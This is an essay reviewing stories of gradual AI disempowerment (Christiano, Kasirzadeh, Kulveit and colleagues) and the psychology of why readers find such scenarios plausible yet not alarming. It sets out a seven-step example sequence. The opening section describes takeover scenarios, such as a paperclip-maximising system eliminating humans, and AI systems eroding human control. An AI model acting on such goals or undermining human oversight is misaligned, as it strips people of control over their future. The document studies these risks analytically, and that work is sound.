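# Plausibility and urgency in stories of gradual AI failure

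## Gradual failure stories and the claim about how they persuade

Stories of how artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to catastrophe fall into two broad kinds. In a takeover story, AI systems seize control quickly, by force, by deception or through a sudden gain in ability. In a gradual failure story, humans lose control of their future through many small steps, none of them decisive. Companies, governments and households hand over work and decisions to AI, usually for sensible reasons, until people can no longer steer their societies.

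The takeover story is the better known of the two. The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, illustrates it with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment popularised by Nick Bostrom. Someone gives a superintelligent system the harmless-sounding goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system will make more if nobody can switch it off and it has more raw material, so it eliminates humans and uses everything within reach, including human bodies, as material. A story like this has a culprit and a moment when things went wrong. Some writers define the danger by such a moment. Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, reserves "existential catastrophe" for a single decisive event and excludes a combination of events that is merely bad in sum.

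A gradual failure story needs an ending that counts as a catastrophe even if nobody dies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes one in which people remain numerous and may be materially prosperous, but have lost both meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and every realistic means of getting it back. The paper scores effective human agency in a given state of the world from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). It separately tracks the estimated probability that the loss is permanent, because a society with a low score today might still recover. Formal authority is a poor guide to either measure, since parliaments and shareholders' meetings could carry on after they had stopped mattering.

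Gradual failure stories start with effects on the labour market and human autonomy and end with loss of control. Official lists of AI risks tend to put these in separate categories. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, the International AI Safety Report 2026 lists possible loss of control under malfunctions, alongside reliability problems, and lists effects on the labour market and human autonomy under systemic risks.

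### Three accounts

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published an early and influential version of the gradual failure story, *What failure looks like*, in 2019. He offered it as "a more realistic picture" than the stereotype of a malicious AI system that surprises its creators. Part I rests on a difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. Trial and error can show which message gets Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it widens the gap between how well we can pursue the two kinds of goal. Institutions work with proxies such as profit or reported crime, which over time stop tracking what people care about. Police forces, for example, eventually reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. People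 repair the proxies for a while, until the work becomes too complex for human reasoning and passes to the same kind of optimisation. Christiano expects real disagreement among educated people about whether anything is wrong, because people will be getting richer and the forces at work will look, over the short term, much like corporate lobbying. There may be no single point at which people agree that the world has gone badly wrong. He calls this "going out with a whimper", and describes a more abrupt ending in Part II. In January 2025, a researcher at the safety organisation Apollo Research wrote in *Catastrophe through Chaos* that something like the scenario in Christiano's post had been their default expectation of how AI goes wrong.

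Kasirzadeh calls the gradual path the "accumulative" hypothesis and contrasts it with the "decisive" one. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller, less severe disruptions build up and weaken a society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and the infringement of rights. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated video and misinformation have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals break into homes through smart mirrors and refrigerators. None of these problems looks existential alone. Kasirzadeh argues that in the decisive pathway one superintelligent system causes the damage,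 reaches almost every part of society and accelerates in one direction, while in the accumulative pathway many different AI systems cause local damage, which spreads through particular clusters of institutions and compounds where the clusters meet. She compares the accumulative pathway to climate change, in which each emission seems minor, and to the frog in slowly heating water.

The third account gave the field its usual name for the process, "gradual disempowerment". In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) ask why economies, states and cultures have served human interests at all, and answer that these systems have needed people to take part in them. People influence them visibly through voting and consumer choice, but also less visibly, because a state or company that depends on human workers has reason to keep them alive,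 educated and reasonably content. That reason weakens as AI becomes the more competitive option in one role after another. Efforts to defend one area also meet pressure from another. For example, a government that tries to protect human jobs faces companies whose growing wealth helps to shape both policy and public opinion. Christiano presented his story as what follows if researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what their operators want. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the 2025 paper, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the loss of control could happen even if they succeed. He also thought the most likely course was a mix of the two, in which a gradual weakening prepares the way for a coup or some other fast loss of power.

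These accounts differ in their causes and endings, but later writers have grouped them. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička treats Kasirzadeh's scenario and that of Kulveit and colleagues as one new class in order to criticise both. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes what they share, perhaps most compactly, as a compounding accumulation of local and often rational delegations.

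### An example in seven steps

The following sequence takes its parts from the three accounts. It contains no attack, no plot and no sudden breakthrough.

1. Firms let AI agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, buy supplies and hire staff. The agents are quicker than the people who did this before, and cheaper.
2. Rival firms follow to cut costs. A manager who would rather keep people in these posts cannot do so for long. Duvenaud expects that putting a human in charge of anything important, such as surgery, will come to look irresponsible.
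3. Wages shrink as a share of national income, and states live on taxes from AI profits. A government in this position, Kulveit and colleagues argue, has little incentive to make sure that its citizens have representation.
4. Officials let AI draft rules and budgets. The early results may well be good. Duvenaud thinks politicians who lean on AI advisers will represent their voters better, at least in the short run.
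5. People get their news and advice mainly from AI. What they know about the first four steps now reaches them through the same kind of system.
6. Governments drop attempts to reverse course as too costly. Christiano's version is that some states really do put on the brakes, and then fall behind economically and militarily.
7. Votes and purchases no longer change what happens. Elections still take place and shops are still open.

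Some research already supports the fifth step. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment patterns in real conversations with AI models, connects everyday reliance on an assistant to the larger scenario. It suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents working alone. If these teams outperform unaided people while their output drifts away from what their human members value, important economic and cultural work drifts too, even though a person is still nominally in charge of each piece.

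Somebody has a respectable reason for each of the first six steps, and the seventh can happen without anyone in the sequence wanting it. The seventh is also hard to date because it is a condition, and the people living in it might disagree for years about whether it had begun.

### The claim and its premises

According to a common view, stories of gradual AI failure are easy to believe because each step looks ordinary, and they fail to alarm people for the same reason. This argument has five premises.

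1. Each step resembles things that readers have already seen.
2. The resemblance makes readers believe each step.
3. Belief in the steps carries over to the whole story.
4. The same resemblance lowers readers' alarm.
5. Readers act only if they both believe the story and feel alarm.

The conclusion is that making the story more familiar leads more people to believe it but makes it less likely to move them to act.

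The storytellers work to create this resemblance. Duvenaud (2025), in *Will AI make us obsolete?*, told readers of the Guardian Weekly that there was a "more mundane way" to lose control of civilisation than rogue AI, and that it required no plots. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* reports the everyday signs he told readers to expect: friends who lose their jobs and struggle to find new ones, companies that freeze hiring because next year's AI will be better, and working days spent accepting an assistant's suggestions. In the interview he added clickbait, which the market rewards even though viewers regret watching it and producers know it is poor. Most readers have less experience of anything like the later steps. Duvenaud had to use Saudi Arabia and its oil as his example of a state that does not need its people's work.

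Step plausibility is how believable a reader finds one event, given the events before it; whole-story plausibility is how believable the reader finds the complete sequence, including its end state. Someone might think it nearly certain that officials will let AI draft budgets once firms have handed over their purchasing and tax revenue has shifted, and still doubt that elections will ever stop mattering. The third premise is that the gap between step plausibility and whole-story plausibility is small. The people who tell the story do not take that for granted. Kulveit and colleagues concede in their lay summary that a gradual loss of control "might sound implausible", and Duvenaud admitted in the interview that any particular scenario "sounds a bit far-fetched", especially to someone who has not seen why each development would seem inevitable at the time.

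Alarm, a felt sense of emergency, is also different from urgency, the judgment that something must be done now because waiting will remove options. A person can make that judgment calmly. Tom Davidson's 2025 post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* addresses urgency. Davidson considers work on AI takeover urgent because it may be too late to respond by the time the danger is apparent, but he asks whether society could deal with the problems of gradual disempowerment as they emerge. A reader who thinks it could has a reason to wait. The fourth premise concerns a reader who has no such reason and does not feel that anything is wrong.

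The image of the frog in heating water can mislead here because it describes people who live through the change and never see the end coming. Christiano's missing point of consensus is also a prediction about people in his future world. The five premises are about today's readers, who get all seven steps in a few minutes and know from the start that the story ends badly. Whatever dulls alarm in people living through the change may or may not have the same effect on these readers.

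The last premise, that people must both believe in a risk and be alarmed by it before they act, closely resembles advice to campaigners. In an Effective Altruism Forum post about public outreach, Noah C. Wilson expects the American public to be most receptive to efforts against risks that it finds "both plausible and highly concerning".

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion follows in full only for some readers. Suppose a researcher grades versions of the story from 0 (entirely strange) to 10 (entirely familiar). One reader believes only versions graded 6 or higher and feels alarm only at versions graded 4 or lower, so no version will move this reader to act. A second reader believes versions graded 4 or higher and feels alarm at those graded 6 or lower. This reader both believes and is alarmed by versions graded 4 to 6, so a writer who starts from a very strange story gains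 by making it more familiar. The premises establish a trade-off, but showing a real conflict also requires knowing where the two thresholds lie and how many people resemble the first reader.

### What "persuasive" can mean

The claim contrasts believing a story with acting on it, but people who call a story persuasive can also mean at least two other things that fall between these.

*Belief* is the reader's acceptance that the events could happen or probably will. *Worry* is concern or distress at the prospect. A reader can believe without worrying. According to the interviewer at 80,000 Hours, some people who responded to the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment when it came out thought its scenarios were likely but not necessarily undesirable. *Priority* is how high a reader ranks the issue among others that compete for attention and money. Someone may worry about AI whenever the subject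 comes up and still rank it well below housing costs and hospitals.

*Action* is what the reader goes on to do, such as writing to a legislator, joining a campaign, changing a vote or giving money. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) treats action as the outcome that counts. It argues that adequate AI policies won't get enough support until some groups of the public demand action, and it judges ways of talking about the risk by whether they help build such a movement. A person can believe in the risk, worry about it and rank it first among issues, yet do nothing because they see nothing to do. Psychologists use the word efficacy for the belief that a response exists, works and is within reach. Gradual failure stories may do little to create this belief, for reasons unrelated to how ordinary they look. Kulveit and colleagues say outright that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping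 the process they describe.

Researchers who ask about only one of these outcomes learn little about the others. Wilson asked separately about concern and support for regulation after respondents received three minutes of educational material about catastrophic AI risk, and reports that 21 per cent said they were "much more concerned" and 32 per cent said they were "much more supportive" of federal regulation. The first figure measures worry. The second is harder to classify, but it is closer to priority than to action because respondents can say what the government should do without doing anything themselves. Neither figure measures whether respondents later acted, for example by calling a member of Congress.

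## What makes readers judge a scenario plausible

The first three premises of the claim are about belief. People can express belief in a story about the future by calling it possible, plausible, probable or credible. These words differ in meaning, but researchers who study scenarios have not settled how. Urueña (2019), in *Understanding "plausibility"*, found no consensus on what plausibility means or how to apply it, even though it is supposed to be a necessary test of any scenario about a new technology.

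### Possible, plausible, probable and credible

In *(Im)Plausibility2*, the philosopher Nordmann orders most of these terms so that each adds a condition to the one before. An event is logically possible if it involves no contradiction, physically possible if it also breaks no law of nature, and technically possible if humans on Earth could bring it about. It is feasible if the money, laws, infrastructure and public attitudes of a particular world would allow it. It is plausible if it is also fairly easy to imagine, so that we "should not be terribly surprised" if it came about. Horse-drawn buses are feasible, since cities once used them, but they are not plausible today. A plausible event is probable if its probability is high enough to count as likely. Nordmann adds that many things happen that seemed implausible beforehand.

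Nordmann uses "credible" to explain "plausible", but "credible" is more useful for a separate judgment about whether an account deserves trust, given who tells it and what evidence they offer.

The seven-step example from the previous section shows how these judgments can differ. All seven steps are possible, because none of them contradicts itself or breaks a law of nature. The first step, in which firms let AI agents buy supplies and hire staff, is also plausible to anyone who has watched a company automate its paperwork. In the seventh, votes and purchases no longer change what happens. Many readers could not say what that would look like, so for them it fails Nordmann's test of being easy to imagine.

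The fourth step can be plausible without being probable. A reader might not be surprised to learn in ten years that officials had let AI draft the national budget, yet still put the chance at one in five, because finance ministries guard their powers and one scandal could end the practice. The whole sequence can also be plausible without being credible. A reader who found it in a brochure from a company that sells AI oversight software could accept every step and still distrust the account. Another reader might trust a panel of forecasters who gave the sixth step a 60 per cent probability, yet be unable to picture any government giving up on reversing course. This reader finds the step probable but not plausible, which is impossible on Nordmann's ladder. The ladder describes how the words relate when people use them carefully, and readers' judgments need not follow its order.

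A story in several steps raises a further problem, which Nordmann calls "plausibility squared". His ladder works for events in a given world, real or invented. In a world where the police can read minds, it is plausible that they will arrest people before a crime. But someone who presents that world as our future also claims that ours will turn into it, which must be judged separately. The later steps of the gradual failure story all have this form. Letting AI draft the budget may be unremarkable in a state that depends on taxes from AI profits and has few human experts left, but readers must also judge how plausible it is that our states will end up in that position. Nordmann knows of no index that combines the two judgments.

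He advises cutting claims about the future back to claims about present trends, and suspects that many would not survive. This is fairly easy for the early steps, since Duvenaud's hiring freezes and working days spent accepting an assistant's suggestions are trends that readers can check against their own offices. It is much harder to say which present trend the seventh step extends.

Nordmann also points out that people's values and expectations would have changed by the time they lived in a future world, and that they cannot judge it now as they would then. At the fifth step, today's readers may find it absurd that a population would not care that elections change nothing, though people who had taken their news and advice from AI for twenty years might not.

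### Why scenario planners avoid probabilities

Scenario planners write accounts of several different futures so that an organisation can prepare for more than one. Most ask whether a future is plausible but decline to estimate how probable it is. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, describe the standard method, known as intuitive logics. Participants list the forces that affect an issue and link them into clusters of causes and effects. For each cluster, they write down the two most extreme outcomes they still consider plausible. They then choose the two clusters that seem most uncertain and most important, cross their outcomes to make a four-square grid, and write a story for each square.

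One reason for leaving out probabilities goes back to planners at the oil company Shell, who avoided them in the 1970s. Assigning probabilities properly requires a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and nobody can list every outcome over several decades. Another reason is that probabilities depend on past events and present knowledge, both of which may understate how extreme the future could be. An organisation that sees a low number may dismiss an outcome it should have prepared for. Both reasons apply to the gradual failure story. No society has yet handed most of its work and decisions to machines, so there are no past cases to count.

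Not all planners accept this. Some methods, such as cross-impact analysis, require a probability for each event. In *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014), Ramírez and Selin argue that the field has wrongly treated probability and plausibility as alternatives and could combine them in several ways. Pendleton, Pritchard and colleagues take a similar view in *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* (2026). They regard probability as essential to disciplined decisions, but argue that a future will guide what an institution does only if people can also imagine it and discuss it with each other.

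Numbers can also confuse readers. Suppose a society could lose control of its future through its economy, its government or its culture, and that these routes exclude one another and each have a probability of 10 per cent. The total is 30 per cent. Earlier experiments had found that people judge an outcome less likely once they learn the probability of every route to it, as if the small figures counted against it. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed those experiments in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* and found that a small subset of people, who gave extremely low ratings, had produced a substantial part of the effect. A writer who puts a figure on each route may therefore make the outcome seem less likely to a few readers, but probably not to most.

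Planners who do not use probability need another way to tell a serious scenario from a fantasy. In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013) propose that a scenario is sufficiently plausible when it holds enough evidence to count as "occurrable", meaning that it could occur. They turn this into a set of indications that a planner can check, and illustrate them with scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. Their standard depends on evidence, whereas Nordmann's depends partly on how easily someone can imagine the event. Duvenaud's example of Saudi Arabia fits the evidence standard well, because an existing state is evidence that others like it could occur, even if readers had never thought of their own country that way. There is much less evidence of this kind for the final step, in which humans permanently lose their influence.

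All of this assumes that people distinguish "plausible" from "probable". Derbyshire and colleagues tested the assumption on 264 university graduates recruited online. Each participant studied diagrams of the causes behind monthly COVID-19 deaths in England and the median house price in the United Kingdom. They saw the current value of each and then gave a high and a low value for a date some months ahead. One group had to give "surprising" values, another "plausible" values and another "probable" ones.

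The word "surprising" led people to give wider ranges. With the simpler diagram, the average gap between the high and low house prices was about £174,000 in the surprising group, £100,000 in the plausible group and £66,000 in the probable group. With the more complex diagram, the gap was about £83,000 in the plausible group and £85,000 in the probable group. Across both diagrams, the plausible range for house prices was slightly wider than the probable one, but the difference was significant only on a one-sided test. For deaths, there was no significant difference. When the researchers asked participants at the end what the words meant, the plausible and probable groups gave similar answers. The extra causes and links in the complex diagrams made no reliable difference to the estimates.

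The participants chose numbers and did not read a story, so the experiment provides little evidence about how convincing a narrative is. It does suggest that if a writer calls gradual disempowerment "plausible", meaning only that it deserves attention, readers may think the writer considers it fairly likely. Survey answers are ambiguous in the same way, since a respondent who calls the story implausible could mean that it could not happen or just that it probably won't.

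### How readers judge scenarios

In *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios*, Schmidt-Scheele (2020) argues that planners rely on plausibility everywhere but have hardly examined what makes a scenario plausible to the people who use it. She gathers possible answers from the philosophy of science, cognitive psychology, narrative theory and linguistics, tests the main hypotheses in an experiment with quantitative and qualitative parts, and draws up a map of indicators. She also uses the map to explain how people's assessments vary with the method behind the scenario, so a scenario's form, as well as its content, can affect whether people believe it.

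Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023) analysed 23 cases in which people tried to make sense of complex situations. In the model they propose in *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking*, people build a story as a string of states and judge the plausibility of each transition from one state to the next. In an example they take from earlier research, a bottle rolls off a shelf and smashes on the floor. Readers supply the cause without effort because they have seen fragile things break. If the bottle melts on the floor instead, readers can still invent a cause, such as a metal room heated like an oven, but the story seems less credible.

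The gradual failure story does well on this account because each of its transitions has an everyday cause, such as lower costs, competition from a rival or a shift in tax revenue. A takeover story that jumps from a laboratory to control of the world's armies leaves the reader to invent the cause, as with the melting bottle. But the model favours any story that explains its transitions, and a takeover story could do that too. Gradual stories also vary in how much they explain. Christiano's version spends many sentences on how institutions come to depend on poor proxies, whereas the seven-step version moves from AI-drafted budgets to powerless voters in a few lines. The model also comes from cases in which people were trying to understand real situations, and a forecast about a whole society over several decades may put different demands on a reader.

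Past experience also mattered in research by Walton and colleagues, cited by Derbyshire and colleagues, in which participants in scenario exercises judged plausibility by "what has gone on before". This is close to judging by resemblance to familiar types, which the next section covers.

Readers sometimes go further and call an unfamiliar event impossible. In *Explaining away the impossible*, German speakers read sentences one word at a time and decided whether the events described were possible. They called predictable events possible almost every time, but did so only about 58 per cent of the time for events that were possible but hard to predict. A separate group of 45 people, who saw the whole sentences and had no time limit, called 84 per cent of the unpredictable events possible. The two tasks differed in more than one respect, so the extra time may not account for the whole difference,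 but the gap suggests that people are more likely to reject unusual events when they read quickly. Someone who skims the seven steps on a phone may reject the last one only because they did not expect it.

Arguments can also change how plausible readers find a scenario. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated possible answers to questions on a five-point scale: impossible, technically possible, plausible, likely and very likely. Some saw the answer alone, while others also saw an argument for it, an argument against it or both, all written by a language model. The arguments shifted the ratings. Questions with short answers are far simpler than the future of a civilisation, but the result is a reason not to treat plausibility as a fixed property of a story. Two readers of the same seven steps could judge the sixth differently if only one of them had read an explanation of why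 governments would find it hard to reverse course.

The review by Klein and colleagues also covers research suggesting that readers may find the gradual failure story less plausible. One hypothesis is that people find information more plausible when it is simpler and requires less conjecture. A story in which economies, states and cultures weaken one another is complex, and its end requires much conjecture. Another model in the review proposes that people find desirable outcomes more plausible. If so, readers may resist the seventh step because they do not want it to be true, even if they accept the reasoning that leads to it. They would presumably resist a takeover for the same reason.

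#### Trust in the teller and the format

Swiss utility executives can choose from many energy scenarios published by universities, companies and non-governmental organisations, but Braunreiter and colleagues (2023) found in *Exploring possible futures or reinforcing the status quo* that they often concentrate on a few. The scenarios are too complex for most users to check, so they choose partly by how familiar they are with the publishing organisation and its style of reporting. They judge credibility before they judge the events in the scenario. Readers of an AI story are in much the same position. They cannot easily check whether tax revenue will shift from wages to AI profits, but they can notice whether the writer is a professor, a newspaper or a company with something to sell.

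Clearer presentation may not increase that trust, at least when the subject is as technical as electricity supply. Xexakis and Trutnevyte (2019), in *Are Interactive Web-Tools for Environmental Scenario Visualization Worth the Effort?*, gave 313 people information about Switzerland's electricity supply in 2035. One group used an interactive website to explore a large database of scenarios, and the other read four scenarios with storylines. The storyline readers did better in a true-or-false quiz, but reported no more trust in the information, or engagement with it, than the other group. Xexakis and Trutnevyte did not measure plausibility, so the storylines might still have made the scenarios seem more plausible than the database did.

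#### Realism and absorption

People also judge how realistic stories are when they know them to be fiction. Cho, Shen and Wilson (2014) call this judgment perceived realism, and they separate plausibility from typicality and consistency. An event is typical if it happens to many people, and a story is consistent if its parts fit together. These distinctions help locate weak points in the seven-step story. A hospital could plausibly forbid a surgeon to operate without AI, but that would hardly be typical. Consistency is a bigger problem. In the fourth step, politicians with AI advisers may represent their voters better than before, but by the seventh step votes no longer matter. A reader who accepts each of these steps separately may still feel that they don't belong in the same story unless the writer explains how the improvement turned into a loss.

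Klein and colleagues report research in which people who became highly absorbed in a story found it more credible. In that research, people also believed stories more when the events were plausible, so absorption and plausibility may well support each other. The seven-step version gives a reader little to be absorbed in because it has no characters. Kasirzadeh's burglars, who break in through a smart refrigerator, are more promising. But this difference comes from how the writers tell their stories, since a writer could turn the seven steps into a gripping novel or reduce a robot uprising to a dull list of stages.

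### Imagining an event can make it seem likelier

Reading a story about the future involves imagining it, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that imagining an event can change how likely it seems. The usual explanation starts from *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973), which proposed that people judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. On this account, an event someone has just imagined seems more likely because it comes to mind easily.

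In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) tested whether imagining an outcome makes people think it more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked 97 undergraduates to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter win rated it as more likely than did those who imagined a Ford win. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had been champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but imagining made no difference to predictions of the team's win-loss record. In both experiments, Carroll asked some students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it, which had no additional effect.

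That last result matters for stories that consist largely of explanation. Earlier researchers had thought that explaining an event made it seem likelier because people forged causal links to it, but for Carroll's students, imagining the event was enough. In a review of this research, the psychologist Derek Koehler (1991) argued that any task that makes people temporarily treat a hypothesis as true can raise their confidence in it. Readers do this with any story about the future. To follow the fourth step of the gradual failure story, they must suppose that the first three have happened. On Koehler's account, this should somewhat increase their belief in the whole story, but it should do the same for a takeover story.

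Other experiments tested personal events rather than public ones. In a study by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982), people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime believed more strongly afterward that these things could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were also more likely to subscribe when a company later offered it. This is rare evidence that imagining changes action as well as belief. However, the action was an ordinary purchase and the imagined outcome was pleasant, while a reader who imagines losing all political influence has no similar purchase to make.

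In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) point out that some older experiments did not let people generate their own events and others did not ask for specific episodes. They therefore had 30 Boston University students name people, places and objects they knew. A computer combined these at random, and the students had 12.5 seconds to imagine each combination as a positive, negative or neutral event that might happen to them within five years. In the final stage, the students rated each event's plausibility from 1 to 5, having imagined half of the events once that day and the other half four times.

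| Kind of event | Plausibility after imagining once | Plausibility after imagining four times |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The increases in plausibility ratings were statistically significant for positive and negative events, but the small increase for neutral events was not. After one attempt, neutral events seemed the most plausible and negative events the least. After four attempts, all three kinds seemed about equally plausible. Students whose plausibility ratings rose the most also tended to report larger increases in how easy, detailed and emotionally arousing the events were, and the link was strongest for arousal.

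If stories about AI work in the same way, the claim about gradual failure may hold only for a first reading, when its bland early steps would seem more plausible than a frightening takeover. Hearing about the takeover again in films, news reports and conversations could make it equally plausible. Emotion would then strengthen belief, whereas the claim expects a trade-off between them. The evidence for this is thin. Thirty students imagined brief encounters with people they knew, and even the negative ones were far less serious than the end of human control. The correlations also cannot show whether arousal made the events more plausible or merely rose along with their plausibility.

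Picturing a future does not always make it seem more likely. In the experiment in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), some participants read a letter about climate change from a future person or a future child, which contrasted a future in which society acts on the problem with one in which it does not. In an analysis of 1,654 participants, those who read the letter from the future person rated the good future 0.42 points less likely, and those who read the child's letter rated it 0.30 points less likely. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs further testing. One possible explanation is that the bad future, described in the same letter, drew attention away from the good one. A story of gradual AI failure that ends with advice on how to avoid the failure might have the same effect.

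The replication record is uneven. In 2016, a large project called Many Labs 3 successfully replicated one of the original availability experiments with about 2,900 participants, finding a much larger effect than the original estimate. But participants in that experiment judged whether a letter comes first or third in more words, which is a very different task from imagining an election. The evidence here on the effect of imagination comes mostly from modest samples of students, and includes a null result in Carroll's paper and another for Szpunar and Schacter's neutral events.

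### Events that are hard to picture

If events seem more likely because they are easy to imagine, then trying to imagine a hard-to-picture event might make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) tested this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* by telling students about an illness that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some students read that it caused low energy, muscle aches and severe headaches, which most people have had and can easily picture. Others read that it caused a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver. The researchers then asked some students in each group to imagine catching the illness and living with its symptoms.

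Students who imagined the illness with familiar symptoms came to think they were more likely to catch it, while those who imagined the illness with obscure symptoms came to think they were less likely to. Presumably the second group found an inflamed liver hard to picture and took that difficulty as a sign that they would not get the illness. This was a mistake, because how easily people can picture an illness doesn't affect their chance of catching it.

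A gradual loss of influence is hard to picture, like the inflamed liver and unlike the headache, because it takes place across thousands of offices and households and no single person sees it happen. Pendleton and colleagues describe a similar problem with climate change, whose long time spans and uneven effects make it hard to picture concretely. They use the term "simulational fluency" for how easily someone can assemble an uncertain future into an ordered sequence of causes and effects. Their paper proposes a framework without testing it, but together with the illness experiment it suggests a problem for the third premise. A reader could easily picture the first few steps and find them plausible but fail to picture the last one, and that failure might make the ending seem unlikely.

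The seven-step story has an additional difficulty that the illness did not have. In its last step, elections continue but their results no longer affect anything. Readers can easily picture voters queuing at a school, marking their ballots and going home, but that scene looks the same as an election today. An obscure symptom is at least part of the illness, whereas nothing in the polling-station scene has gone wrong. A reader who pictures it may well not notice any difficulty in imagining the last step, and then the result of Sherman and colleagues would not apply. The story would seem ordinary to the end, consistent with the claim about gradual failure, and the reader might believe that the election would take place without believing that voters had lost their influence.

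We can't tell from the experiment which of these happens with AI stories. The students judged their own chance of catching an illness within a short time, while readers of AI stories judge what will happen to a society over decades. The researchers also told the students to imagine the symptoms, whereas most readers of an article can skip this effort. To find out, someone would have to give people the same ending with and without a concrete scene, then measure how easily they pictured the ending and how likely they thought it was.

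Pendleton and colleagues recommend turning abstract risks into situations with particular people, places, constraints and consequences, while marking which details are only illustrative. For the seventh step, a writer could describe a minister who orders her department to stop using an AI system and learns that nobody there can still do the work without it. This scene shows the loss of influence in a form that is easier to picture. But it also gives the story something like a decisive moment, which a gradual failure story is supposed to lack.

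## Representativeness: why familiar steps feel likely

The first two premises of the claim are that each step of a gradual failure story resembles something readers have already seen, and that this resemblance makes them believe the step. Psychologists call judging likelihood by resemblance "representativeness". *Judgments Of and By Representativeness* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) quotes a 1972 definition in which people judge how probable an uncertain event is by the degree to which it is "similar in essential properties to its parent population" and "reflects the salient features of the process by which it is generated". Suppose someone picks 100 people at random from a large population that is half male and half female. A sample of 53 men and 47 women looks more representative than an even split, because its unevenness reflects the randomness of the draw, but the even split is more likely.

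Representativeness covers several relations, and two of them matter for AI stories. An instance can be representative of a category, which depends mainly on similarity. A robin is representative of birds because it has the features that most birds share and few that they lack. An effect can also be representative of a cause, which depends on what people believe about causes. Someone who thinks that capital punishment prevents kidnappings will find a fall in kidnappings representative of capital punishment, whether or not the belief is true.

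### Resemblance and base rates

Judging by resemblance often works, because probable events are usually more representative than improbable ones. It goes wrong when people neglect other information, such as the base rate, which is how common something is in general. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 people the reverse. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random, and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer. One description was of Jack, a careful, conservative man of 45 who had no interest in politics and spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

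The two groups should have given very different answers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that Jack is an engineer equal the odds before anyone reads the description, multiplied by how much better the description fits engineers than lawyers. That multiplier is the same for both groups, so the odds in the group with 70 engineers should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4 times, the odds in the other group. If people who were told there were 30 engineers put Jack's chance at 50 per cent, those who were told there were 70 should have put it at about 84 per cent. Across the five descriptions, the actual averages were 50 and 55 per cent.

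The participants understood the base rates. When they judged a man about whom they knew nothing, one group answered 30 per cent and the other 70 per cent. But they ignored these figures when given even a useless description. Kahneman and Tversky described Dick, a capable and well-liked man of 30, without giving any clue to his profession, and the median answer in both groups was 50 per cent.

Later experiments found a weaker effect. Kahneman and Tversky (1996) reviewed them in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* and concluded that people generally give stated base rates too little weight but do not ignore them. People use base rates more when the rates come after the description, or when the researcher encourages participants to think like statisticians.

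### What the steps resemble

An AI-run firm might lobby a regulator for a looser rule by sending a well-prepared brief and mentioning the jobs at stake. This kind of event is familiar from the news, and Christiano compares the forces in his story to corporate lobbying. A reader who judges by resemblance will find the event likely without asking how often AI-run firms have lobbied.

Most of the seven steps have a familiar counterpart like this. AI agents that buy supplies resemble the software that already reorders stock for supermarkets. A budget drafted by AI resembles one drafted by consultants, and a government that gives up on reversing course resembles any government that drops a reform because of its cost.

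Belief in the early steps can still be reasonable. Firms often cut costs and copy their rivals, so a reader who relied entirely on base rates would also expect the first two steps. Because resemblance and frequency both make these steps seem likely, we can learn little from readers' belief about which of the two they are using.

At the sixth step, readers can easily recall a government that abandoned an expensive reform, but the base rate also includes governments that successfully regulated an industry against its wishes. The answers about Jack and Dick suggest that a good description of the failure will make readers give too little weight to the successes.

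The seventh step resembles familiar events less closely. The obvious counterpart is a sham election, in which people vote although the result is already fixed. But in a sham election someone fixes the result, usually a ruler who intends to stay in power, and the gradual failure story has no such person. The first premise is therefore much better supported for the beginning of the story than for its end.

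Familiar steps also bring familiar outcomes to mind. Lobbying typically ends in a tax break or a weaker safety rule. A reader who accepts the lobbying because it looks ordinary may expect an ordinary result rather than the permanent loss of human influence, which is not a representative effect of lobbying.

### Large outcomes seem to need large causes

In a thesis on the psychology of conspiracy theories, Brotherton (2013) describes this side of representativeness as the assumption that like causes like. Children tend to assume that a loud noise came from a heavy object. Adults similarly expect major events in society to have major causes.

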